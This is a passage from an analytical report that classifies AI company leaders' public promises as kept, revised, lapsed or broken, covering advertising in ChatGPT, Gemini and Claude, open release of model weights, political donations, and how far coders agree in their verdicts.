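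The institute is an advocacy organisation as well as a scorer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. One of them, Sneha Revanur, runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation. One of the institute's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A company could reject that policy position and still keep every promise it had made. Shared concern about AI probably lowers every company's grade, so the companies' ranking is better evidence than their letter grades.

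Mistral, which came last, also objects to the ranking. It told Axios that the Index penalises open-source work like its own. Businesses that use its open-weight models decide how to adapt them and can build in the controls they need. Mistral also argues that outside scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe. Mistral has a commercial interest in this approach, but its objection is fair for some indicators. One is whether a company stops users from removing safeguards by further training, which a developer can hardly do after releasing the weights. The objection does not explain the rest of Mistral's grade, because a company that publishes weights can also publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy.

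For AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman listed actions that companies should take to make AI safer, then assessed what each company was doing. He launched it without funding or an affiliation, so he had no employer or donor to please, but he relied on his judgement alone to choose and weight the actions. One early complaint was that it marked companies down for releasing model weights. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated it on 15 September 2025, so it doesn't cover what companies did in 2026.

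Campaign groups also publish scorecards, including a tracker of companies' promises at the 2024 Seoul summit and a report card on OpenAI. Only failing grades are useful to a campaign, so these scorecards are most valuable for the documents they turn up. Academic scorers have interests too, though milder ones. Bommasani, for example, had worked on a transparency index that inspired the White House study's method, and the study recommends more transparency.

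Agreement among these projects is not independent confirmation. The Index takes its indicators and evidence on safety frameworks from SaferAI, a non-profit that publishes its own ratings of those frameworks. For technical safety research, it draws on AI Lab Watch.

### Whether vague promises are worth tracking

Some people who follow the companies closely think tracking commitments is overrated and the time would be better spent looking at what companies do. They say most commitments are so weak or vague that a company could comply with all of them and still be unsafe. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that even a reward programme "that excludes many issues with models arguably complies" with the White House text. A public list of broken promises might also do harm, because it would include a company that makes several real commitments and breaks a few but leave out one that never makes any,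 even though the first is often better.

To address the worry about incentives, a coder can first list the desirable actions and then record whether each company made no promise, promised the action or did it. A company that stays silent then looks worse than one that tries. This method doesn't make vague promises more precise, but the coder can mark them "too vague to judge" and leave them out of the rate. A high share of such entries shows how little the company has put at risk.

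Conduct is a better guide than statements to how dangerous a company is, and a regulator with time to examine only one should examine conduct. But a legislator deciding whether to accept another promise in place of a law needs to know how the earlier promises turned out, and even a complete list of current practices doesn't include that.

### A reversal that critics wanted

In August 2025, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a new $100 million political network (Fortune, 2025). It is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and it supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. The group said Brockman and his wife Anna would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. In February 2026, it told the New York Times that the second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter.

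The second $25 million donation did not arrive in the first or second quarter, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In June Brockman wrote to OpenAI staff on Slack that he and his wife had given $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time". He made no public announcement, and the Times first reported the story on 30 September.

By then the committee had become a liability. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, describes its campaigns against candidates who wanted stricter AI rules and the backlash that followed. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, attributes Brockman's retreat to pressure from OpenAI's staff. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival committee, said pressure had come from inside and outside the company. In July, OpenAI employees announced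 that they would pool more than $200,000 for the Alliance. That announcement can't have prompted Brockman's message, which came earlier.

One coder could reasonably call this broken. The committee named an amount and a date, the date passed, and the money didn't come. The June message came too late to count as a revision before the test, and Brockman sent it to staff rather than the public.

Another coder could start from who made the promise and choose "silently lapsed". Both Stan and Yildirim attribute the $50 million to the committee, so there may be no statement by Brockman himself to judge. He didn't correct the figure and paid half of it, which suggests an intention, but the first-quarter deadline was the committee's. Without that deadline, there is only a plan to give the second half during 2026, and in early December that year isn't over. "No plans" also leaves him free to change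 his mind.

The second verdict is better, as long as the record names the committee as the source and the verdict is changed to "broken" if a pledge with that date is found in Brockman's own words. The entry belongs under his name and should not count towards OpenAI's rate, because he said he gave in a personal capacity and OpenAI wrote that no outside political group spoke for it.

Neither verdict should depend on whether the donation was a good idea. A coder who disliked the committee may be tempted to call the withdrawal a revision because that sounds more respectable. To check for this bias, the coder can imagine that Brockman pledged the money to the Guardrails Alliance, then withdrew half of it after investors complained. If the verdict changes, the coder is judging the cause being funded. A separate field can record whether the change was welcome. A forecaster will want both this and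 the verdict, since a leader who gives way to staff on a donation might also give way to investors on a safety rule.

### Measuring how far coders agree

Two people should judge every statement separately, then compare. The plain percentage of matching verdicts flatters them, because they would match on some by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of verdicts on which they agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

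In the White House study, the two scorers initially agreed on 363 of 480 scores, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. About 53% of the final scores were a yes. If each scorer said yes that often, they would have agreed about half the time by chance ($0.53^2+0.47^2\approx0.50$), so kappa is roughly 0.51, only halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The scorers initially disagreed on about seven of the 30 indicators per company, and OpenAI and Anthropic are one indicator apart in the final ranking, so it would be unwise to conclude that either did better. Outsiders can't do this calculation for the *AI Safety Index* because the institute keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential.

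Coders can disagree in more ways with seven verdicts than with yes and no, and some disagreements matter more than others. Confusing "revised" with "lapsed" is a smaller error than confusing "kept" with "broken". Weighted kappa accounts for this by assigning a penalty to each pair of verdicts. The researchers should set these penalties before they see any results.

A low kappa usually means the rules need improving. In the Brockman case, the coders agree on the facts but disagree about whether a committee can make a promise on a donor's behalf. A written rule on that point would settle this case and later ones like it. If coders still disagree under the rules, the researchers can publish both verdicts and calculate the rates with each. In the invented set of 40 promises, moving two disputed cases from "revised" to "broken" doubles the number of broken promises, while the share kept in full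 stays at 40%.

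## What leaders said about advertising and other ways of making money

Advertising is a good test of these rules because a company decides for itself whether to sell ads, and anyone with a free account can see when they appear. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all made statements about ads in their chatbots, ranging from an expression of dislike to a promise.

### How ads came to ChatGPT

According to Search Engine Land, Altman said in 2024 that he hated ads "as an aesthetic choice" and liked that people who paid for ChatGPT could "know the answers they're getting are not influenced by advertisers". His tone later changed in stages.

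| Date | Words | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2024 | Altman: "a last resort for us" | 1 |
| December 2024 | Friar: "no active plans to pursue advertising" | 2 |
| March 2025 | Altman: "maybe there's a tasteful way we can do ads" | None |
| Mid-2025 | Altman: "I'm not totally against it" | None |
| October 2025 | Altman: "there probably is some cool ad product we can do" | None |
| 16 January 2026 | OpenAI: tests "in the coming weeks" | 3 |

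Altman's three remarks from 2025 have no level because they don't commit him to anything. They are still worth recording because each is more favorable to advertising than the one before.

In March 2025 he still preferred another idea, that OpenAI could take a commission of about 2% when somebody bought a product they had found through Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks. He said OpenAI would never "take money to change placement". Two months later OpenAI announced that it had hired Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart, to run its consumer products. She had previously run the Facebook app, which, like Instacart, sells advertising.

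By October, Search Engine Land reported that OpenAI was adding staff to sell ads. An internal document forecast $1 billion in 2026 from "free user monetization", which the site took to mean advertising. But Altman said in the same period that he did not yet know what the ad product would be.

The launch then slipped. On 2 December 2025 OpenAI declared a "code red" and moved its resources to improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. Simo announced the ads on 16 January. Altman explained that many people "want to use a lot of AI and don't want to pay" (quoted in Tom's Guide's *People want to use a lot of AI*). Five days after the announcement, Friar defended the decision at Davos, saying that OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in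 ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026)).

The tests began on 9 February for adults in the United States on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) records what followed. On 26 March the company said it would expand to Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the coming weeks. In May it opened a self-service platform where businesses could buy ads without a salesperson. On 7 May it announced pilots in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, again "in the coming weeks", and on 11 August it reported that ads had launched in all five.

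OpenAI had also said "in the coming weeks" in January, 24 days before the first tests, but the wait after the May announcement may have lasted almost 14 weeks. "Kept" is still a fair verdict, because the phrase sets no firm deadline and some of the five countries may have had ads before the August update. But a forecaster should take the phrase from OpenAI to mean anything from one month to three.

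### Whether listeners could rely on "last resort"

The case that Altman promised nothing rests mostly on his hedged remarks at Harvard and his refusal in March 2025 to say what OpenAI would never do. Calling advertising a "last resort" also implies that the company might use it once other options run out, so running ads at that point would be consistent with what he said.

Listeners still had some grounds for relying on him. He ran the company and could influence the choice he was describing. He also gave reasons, which suggested a more settled view than a bare "no plans" would have. His concern about advertisers influencing answers would apply in any year and at any level of revenue. And "last resort" implied that the company would turn to advertising only if other income fell short.

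OpenAI's own announcement suggests that its other income had not fallen short. The company called its business and subscription income "already strong" and presented ads as one part of a "diverse revenue model". That describes an extra source of income, which is hard to reconcile with ads being a last resort.

Altman has a better defence in OpenAI's finances. Roughly 5% of users were paying, and an insider told the Financial Times, according to Tom's Guide, that they supplied about 70% of revenue. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $20 billion and its projected capital spending at $115 billion by 2029. Subscription revenue could be strong and still fall far short of that spending.

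On balance, the best verdict is "openly revised before it was tested". Altman's remark gave listeners good reason to think that ads were not coming soon, though not that they would never come, and none appeared for 21 months. He also made his change of mind public well before ads launched, but in scattered interviews that a ChatGPT user could easily have missed.

The change was also smaller than the headline words suggest, because OpenAI still says it will not allow the arrangement he found most troubling, in which advertisers pay to change the answers. But OpenAI now shows ads despite his aesthetic objection, even to people who pay for ChatGPT on the Go plan.

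### The limits OpenAI set

OpenAI set several limits on its advertising. They vary considerably in strength, and the table shows the status of each, based on the company's published account.

| Limit | Wording | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Ads are "always separate and clearly labeled" | 4 | Kept so far in the formats OpenAI has shown |
| Answers | Ads "do not influence the answers" | 4 | Kept so far, on OpenAI's word |
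| Privacy | "we never sell your data to advertisers" | 4 | Kept so far, on OpenAI's word |
| Minors | No ads for users known or predicted to be under 18, "during our test" | 3 | In force for the US test; unclear afterwards |
| Sensitive topics | No ads near health, mental health or politics, "during our test" | 3 | In force for the US test; unclear afterwards |
| Dearer tiers | Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise "will not include ads" | 3 | Kept so far |
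| A way out | "We'll always offer a way to not see ads" | 4 | Kept so far |

Outsiders can easily check how ads are labelled and which tiers carry them, but not the most important promise, that ads won't influence ChatGPT's answers. In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics", but this measures whether users trust the answers, and they might still trust answers that ads had changed. A better test would be to ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions from accounts with and without ads, many times because its answers vary anyway, and compare how often it recommends the advertised brands. This would still miss any influence that OpenAI had built into the model for all users.

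The rules on minors and sensitive topics are the most likely to change. Tom's Guide noticed in January that OpenAI had left open whether they would outlast the test. The February post goes further, following the rules with the sentence "We'll expand responsibly as safeguards mature". OpenAI called the overseas programmes "pilots" in March and May, but in August it wrote that ChatGPT Ads had "launched". If a launch ends the test, both limits have already expired, and OpenAI could show an ad beside a question about depression without contradicting anything it wrote in January. The company may well still be applying them. A parent or regulator who wants to depend on these limits should ask for the same rules without the words "during our test".

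The promise about paid tiers has a gap too. OpenAI promised to always offer "a paid tier that's ad-free", in the singular. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* points out that this leaves room for ads on other paid tiers. If OpenAI put ads on Plus but kept Pro ad-free, it would reverse a stated plan without breaking the promise. Free users can already turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

In January OpenAI planned to start by choosing ads "based on your current conversation". When the test began weeks later, it was also using past chats and earlier responses to ads. The January principles had mentioned that users could turn personalisation off, which implied that there would be some. The change widened the stated plan rather than breaching it, but a user who read only the first post would have expected less use of their history.

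### Google's "no plans" and the DeepMind vacancy

Google began by denying an Adweek report about ads in Gemini. On 8 December 2025, Taylor said there were "no current plans" for them and blamed the report on "uninformed, anonymous sources", as quoted in 9to5Google's *Google says there are ‘no plans’ to put ads* (2025). According to PPC Land's *Google denies Gemini ads despite advertiser briefings on 2026 rollout*, those sources were buyers at advertising agencies, and the report described talks with at least two clients. Hassabis gave much the same answer in January, after OpenAI's announcement gave Google a chance to present itself as the alternative.

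Google's position had softened by April, when Schindler said the company was open to ads in the Gemini app. According to an automated summary from DoNews' *谷歌正为Gemini App开发对话驱动广告* (2026), Google was willing to bring over ad formats that had already worked in its other AI products. If that is right, the ads in AI Mode were in effect a trial for Gemini, and "no plans for the Gemini app" was a narrow statement, since Google was already learning how to run such ads.

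DeepMind's listing for an engineering director, which journalists reported in early December 2026, is much more specific. Horne reports that it describes ads that draw on several messages in a chat, not just the latest one. The director's team would look for signs that a user might buy something and match that user with a paid product. Dosi (2026) notes in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* that there is no launch date.

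Dergarabedian (2026), in *Gemini sumará anuncios en sus chats*, writes that the plan breaks Google's public commitments on privacy. Neither Taylor's statement nor Hassabis's mentions privacy, so they can't support that charge. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 26 October, is a better place to look for such a commitment. It includes the question "Do you use my Gemini Apps chats to show me ads?" The answer is worth archiving because Google could change it before showing the first ad.

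Both executives' statements therefore count as "kept", but only in the sense that nothing published shows a plan on the day they spoke. The job listing shows that "no current plans" was a poor guide to the following year. It also makes ads in Gemini considerably more likely, though companies sometimes leave posts unfilled or cancel the project.

*Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) covered the plan for Search Engine Land on 7 December. The same day, the site reported that ChatGPT's ads were bringing in money at a rate of $3 billion a year, which also gives Google a new reason to hurry.

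### Anthropic's promise that Claude will stay free of ads

On 4 February 2026, between OpenAI's announcement and its first tests, Anthropic wrote in *Claude is a space to think* that "Claude will remain ad-free". It ruled out sponsored links beside a conversation, answers influenced by advertisers, and product placements that the user did not ask for. This is a level 4 statement and the strongest any of the three companies has made about whether to carry ads at all.

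Anthropic's pledge to keep Claude ad-free has an exit clause. If the company needs to "revisit this approach", it will be "transparent about our reasons for doing so". MacRumors' *Anthropic Promises Claude Will Remain Ad-Free* (2026) said that the company "gives itself an out". The clause promises an explanation but no advance notice, so Anthropic could publish its reasons on the day the ads appeared. Under the tests used here, that would count as a breach with an explanation.

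Anthropic made the promise harder to abandon by advertising it. It ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked the idea of an AI adviser slipping sales pitches into its advice. The money for the airtime is spent whether or not Anthropic keeps the promise, but a reversal would embarrass the company in front of the millions of people who now associate Claude with having no ads. The campaign also drew a promise from Altman, who replied that OpenAI "would obviously never run ads in the way Anthropic depicts them", according to PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot*. That promise belongs in OpenAI's file at level 4, next to the rule on answers.

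Anthropic would also find it awkward to take back the reasons it gave. It argued that even ads kept apart from the answers would tempt a company to maximise the time people spend in the product, and that advertising incentives "tend to expand over time". OpenAI's conduct can test that second prediction. OpenAI's ad programme spread to more countries in its first six months, but the company says its core principles have not changed. Six months is too short to tell whether the prediction is right.

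In October Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), where a false statement can expose a company to claims from investors. The cover page says the company must balance "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". That wording neither requires nor forbids ads. The filing attributes revenue to metered use of the models and to subscriptions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found "no ad tier, no sponsored answer and no audience product" in it. The filing is good evidence that Anthropic was not selling ads in October, but it describes the business at that time and is not a second promise.

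Anthropic's promise not to run ads has cost it very little so far. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* says its growth has come mostly from corporate customers, and Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, counts 11,900 customers worth more than $100,000 each. MediaPost also cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, against 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. When the promise was new, Neowin's *Anthropic commits to no-ads policy for Claude AI* argued that a small consumer audience makes a firm stance easier.

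A rough calculation shows how much easier. If Claude earned as much from ads per user as ChatGPT does, and its share of American users is a fair guide to its audience, it would take in about $440 million a year (5.4/36.6 of $3 billion). Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or $46 billion a year at that rate, so ads would add about 1%. ChatGPT's advertising is less than a year old and will probably grow, but even ten times as much ad revenue would be under a tenth of Anthropic's revenue.

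The promise will mean more if Anthropic keeps it when money is short. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported in June that businesses, Anthropic's biggest customers, were becoming uneasy about how much they spend on AI. Anthropic also owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing power. If business customers cut back while those bills fell due, Anthropic would be more tempted to make money from Claude's free users. Until something like that happens, the verdict is "kept so far", which is weak evidence that Anthropic would keep a promise that cost it a large share of its income.

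### Adult content in ChatGPT

Altman's statements about sexual content differ because the company announced something and then did not do it. In August 2025 the video journalist Cleo Abram asked him for an example of a decision that was good for the world but bad for winning. He answered that OpenAI had not "put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT yet". Because of the word "yet", this described only the present and made no commitment about the future, but he offered it as an example of restraint.

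On 14 October he wrote on X that OpenAI would allow "erotica for verified adults" in December, as it extended its age checks. After criticism he added that the company was not "the elected moral police of the world". The announcement is compatible with his August answer on a strict reading, since written erotica is not an avatar. But anyone who had taken that answer as a sign of where OpenAI drew the line would have been surprised ten weeks later.

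The October post is a level 3 statement with a clear deadline, so it is much easier to judge than anything Altman said about ads. OpenAI did not release the feature in December, and Simo had by then given a new date, the first quarter of 2026. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the project indefinitely. On that evidence the December plan is "broken", though Simo's notice of the delay makes the breach less serious. The verdict would change to "kept late" if OpenAI released the feature after all. Many people who worry about chatbots and mental health were glad of the outcome, and their reaction belongs in the separate field for whether a change was welcome.

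### What came before the change

Both companies that moved towards ads were under financial pressure. OpenAI had to cover the cost of serving hundreds of millions of users who paid nothing. Dergarabedian and Dosi both link Google's plan to weaker income from search, since AI answers earn less than traditional pages of links. But Anthropic also has enormous costs and has not moved towards ads. Financial pressure seems to predict advertising only where a company also has a large audience of free users to show ads to.

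Softer language was the first public sign of a move toward ads. Altman spoke of a "tasteful way" to do ads ten months before OpenAI's announcement, and Schindler expressed openness to them about seven months before the DeepMind listing. Both executives stopped giving reasons against ads and started describing what kind would be acceptable. That shift is more useful to a forecaster than whether an executive says "no plans".

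Hiring came next. OpenAI recruited Simo eight months before she announced the ads, and Google posted a listing for its director before announcing anything. A company has little reason to pay an advertising team if it plans to stay out of advertising, so a job listing is harder to fake than an interview answer. It is also usually easier to find than an internal budget.

These signs come from a few cases that people noticed because ads arrived or seem about to. Nobody has counted the executives who began to speak favourably of an idea that their company never carried out, and the adult-content plan shows that even a plan publicly announced for a particular month can fail to happen. For Claude, the equivalent signs would be an Anthropic executive speculating about tasteful ads, or a job posting for someone to sell them.

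## What leaders said about open release of models and research

A company can publish one part of a model and withhold the others, so judging whether it has been "open" is harder than checking whether ChatGPT carries ads, which anyone can see.

### What a company can open

A paper explains how a system works and how well it performs. Code lets other people run the same procedure. Weights let them run and modify the model, and training data shows what the model learned from. Each part has a licence that may limit who can use it and for what.

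Two releases by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show that "open" can mean releasing different parts of a model. In March 2024, xAI released the base model of Grok-1, which had not yet been tuned into a chatbot, according to Data Phoenix. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* lists weights for the finished chatbot but no base weights, training code or information about the data.

People often take a promise to release one part of a model as a promise to release all of it, because the vocabulary comes from software. Nobody can rebuild a model from its weights the way a programmer can usually rebuild a program from its source code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, objected in July 2023 that Llama 2 was not open source because Meta restricted its use, as Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’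 He’s Pushing* recounts. A record of an openness promise therefore needs two extra fields, one for the part promised and one for the licence.

### OpenAI from 2015 to gpt-oss

OpenAI's founding announcement of 11 December 2015, which the Future of Life Institute reproduced, said researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". It didn't mention weights or data. As quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), it also said that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", which left OpenAI room to withhold work on safety grounds. Musk, a co-founder, saw no conflict between openness and safety at the time. He argued that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", according to The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit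 AI research company*.

In private, the founders expected OpenAI to be less open. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from the result, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing everything was right for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk sued it.

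The announcement never said how long the openness would last, so the email doesn't make it false. But a researcher who joined because of the openness was relying on a policy that two of the founders already expected to drop and valued partly because it attracted researchers.

OpenAI told the public in its April 2018 charter that "safety and security concerns" would probably reduce its publishing. In February 2019 it described the language model GPT-2 in a paper but withheld the full model, citing the risk of malicious use. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, after finding "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

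In June 2020, OpenAI offered access to GPT-3 only through its own servers. Of the three reasons it gave, the first was that selling access paid for its research, and the third was that it could respond to misuse more easily. With GPT-4, in March 2023, it also withheld most of the technical details from its paper. The technical report omitted the model's size, hardware, data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" (passage reproduced on downes.ca).

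Sutskever defended the change that week, saying of the earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong" (Fortune, 2023). Boucher's *Incoming hot take on this Verge article about someone from OpenAI* quotes his prediction that in a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". More than three years later, that prediction has not come true, as OpenAI itself has since published weights again.

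"Openly revised before it was tested" is a fair verdict on what OpenAI withheld for safety, because OpenAI had given notice of this in its charter. But the only reasons it gave there for publishing less were safety and security. For research withheld to stay ahead of competitors, "silently lapsed" fits better than "broken", since OpenAI had only said it would encourage publication.

On 31 January 2025, in a question-and-answer session on Reddit, Altman wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history". Willison (2025) includes his qualifications that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" and that the matter was not the company's highest priority. Willison presents the remark as an answer about model weights, while the AFP report in Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) mentions a question about publishing research. The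 scope a reader recorded would therefore depend on which account they read.

The remark didn't commit Altman to anything, but in March he announced a plan to release an open-weight model "in the coming months". He postponed the release twice, the second time for more safety tests. The plan counts as kept because OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, and their Apache 2.0 licence permits nearly any use.

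In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for classifying content. It also publishes the code of its programming tool Codex, but not the weights of the flagship models Codex runs on. OpenAI's position is therefore now roughly the one Altman hinted at in 2025, with smaller models open and the best ones closed.

### Meta closes its best model, then opens a version

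In a letter of 23 July 2024, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta was "committed to open source AI". His reasons were that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed platform, as it had on Apple's, and that outside developers would improve the models. He also argued that open models would be safer because more people could inspect them, and that they would stop power from concentrating in a few companies. He added that Meta didn't sell access to models, so releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue" (quoted in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*).

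The letter sounds like a level 4 promise, but it names no model and no date. Three months earlier, in April 2024, Zuckerberg had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do", and said Meta would hold back a model if a qualitative change in its abilities made release irresponsible.

Zuckerberg's tone changed on 30 July 2025, when he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns (Nolan, 2025). A Meta spokesperson said the company would go on training both open and closed models and that its position was "unchanged", which was correct on the wording alone.

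Meta then released its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model that people paid to use, according to the Oman Observer's *Meta unveils an open version of its most powerful AI model* (2026). The 2024 letter's point about revenue no longer held.

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg changed direction again. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would "resume" releasing some open models. Meta published Muse Glimmer that day, a model with 30 billion parameters under Apache 2.0 (Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*), and said a version of Muse Spark 1.2 would follow in the coming weeks. The Oman Observer described Glimmer as "nearly identical" to Muse Spark and reported that Spark would stay closed. On 15 October, however, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters (Meta (2026), *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight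 Model to Date*).

The wait was 66 days, so the August plan counts as kept if "weeks" is read as loosely as it had to be for OpenAI's ad launches. Meta's main model of 2026 now has an open-weight version, but Meta gave it additional safety training, so it may not behave exactly like the one Meta serves to its own customers. Its licence has "limited commercial terms" under which "many developers" can use it for free, which means that some can't, whereas Glimmer's licence has no such limit.

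In June 2026, a coder could have defended a verdict of "silently lapsed" for the 2024 letter, because Meta had released no major open language model since Llama 4 in April 2025. After October, the better verdict is "kept so far", with a note of the sixteen-month gap.

### xAI's dated promises

Musk gives dates more often than the other two, so his record is easier to judge.

| When he said it | What he promised | Outcome | Verdict |
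|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March 2024 | To open Grok "this week" | Base weights on Sunday 17 March | Kept |
| February 2025 | Grok 2 once Grok 3 is stable, "probably within a few months" | Weights in late August 2025 | Kept, with no firm deadline |
| Early August 2025 | Grok 2 the following week | Weights about a week late | Kept late |
| Late August 2025 | Grok 3 "in about 6 months" | No release found by July 2026 | Broken |

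Quartz reported both the first promise and its fulfilment six days later. The second promise came with a general rule, which The Independent quoted, omitting only the words "of Grok": "we will open-source the last version when the next version is fully out". Under that rule, Grok 4 should be open-sourced once Grok 5 is mature.

Musk called the model xAI uploaded in August 2025 Grok 2.5, but its repository is named grok-2. Its licence was tighter than the Apache 2.0 licence xAI had used for Grok-1. The engineer Tim Kellogg described the new licence as "custom with some anti-competitive terms" in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate* reported that the terms limited commercial derivatives.

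Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, made Musk's promise to open Grok 3 slightly firmer by changing "about 6 months" to "within the next six months". Under either wording, the release was due around the end of February 2026. On 8 February, somebody asked Musk on X whether xAI would open Grok 3, and he answered "Yes". TechBriefly (2026) wrote that this "fulfills a pledge", but Musk had only repeated his pledge.

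The evidence that he then missed the date is thin. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3* summarises a Reddit discussion from around July in which users complained that the model was still unavailable. A coder should check xAI's page on Hugging Face, where the company published Grok 2, and change the verdict to "kept late" if the Grok 3 weights have appeared since.

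xAI has opened other things in the meantime. It published the X recommendation algorithm in January 2026 and the code of Grok Build, its programming tool, in July, after a backlash over privacy. Willison (2026) went through that code and found disabled remnants of a feature that had uploaded users' files to Google's cloud. Publishing the code let an outsider check something users cared about, but it did nothing to meet the promise about Grok 3.

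### Developers that kept releasing weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has the clearest record of following through. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview that the company would not go closed, when interviewers were citing OpenAI and France's Mistral as firms that had. DeepSeek released the weights of V3 that December and of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. A month later it announced that it would open-source five code repositories in one week, one a day, and did so on schedule. By August 2025 its V3.1 was among the Chinese models leading the open field, along with Qwen, Kimi and GLM, according to Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months*. The verdict on Liang's statement is "kept so far".

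Others kept releasing open models but held some back. Alibaba still publishes Qwen models, and Willison was running Qwen 3.8 on a laptop in November 2026. But Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. Mistral released its first model under Apache 2.0 in 2023, then sold Mistral Large (February 2024) and Mistral Medium 3 (2025) only as a service. It returned to Apache 2.0 for Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.

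These companies had commercial reasons to stay open. A developer that is little known abroad gains users by giving weights away, and a customer who distrusts Chinese servers can run the model on its own machines. As with Anthropic's pledge on ads, keeping a promise that required little sacrifice is weak evidence that a company would keep a harder one. Alibaba closed its largest Qwen model, the one it could most easily charge for, which hints that its openness may give way when there is more money to be made.

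### Safety or advantage

Companies that keep a model closed usually cite safety, while critics usually suspect a commercial motive. The safety argument is that nobody can recall published weights and users can train the safeguards out of them, so a company that discovers a dangerous ability after release can do nothing about it. The commercial argument is that weights and training methods are what the company sells, and publishing them gives expensive work to rivals.

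Leaders have cited safety both for releasing models openly and for withholding them, so the reason a company gives does little to separate the two. In 2015 Musk thought wide access was the best protection against misuse. OpenAI cited the risk of misuse when it withheld GPT-2. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Zuckerberg warned that control of superintelligence by a few people or institutions would be worse for everyone else. He offered open models as part of the answer.

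The timing of a closure is better evidence of the motive. A closure made for safety should follow a worrying test result or a case of misuse, while one made for advantage should follow a lead over rivals or the start of sales. Suppose that companies closing for safety publish an alarming finding first in six cases out of ten, and companies closing for advantage do so in one out of ten. A published finding would then multiply the odds of the safety explanation by six. The absence of one would cut those odds by only a little more than half (0.4/0.9 is about 0.44), because a company closing for safety might keep its finding private.

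OpenAI withheld GPT-4's parameter count, which would help a competitor decide what to build but would not help a fraudster. Sutskever put staying ahead of competitors first among the reasons for secrecy, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Stop Questioning OpenAI's Open-Source Policy*. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI*, a talk published in April 2023, he argued that opening powerful future models would be irresponsible but said that current capability was "not that high", in the organisers' summary, though OpenAI had already closed its models.

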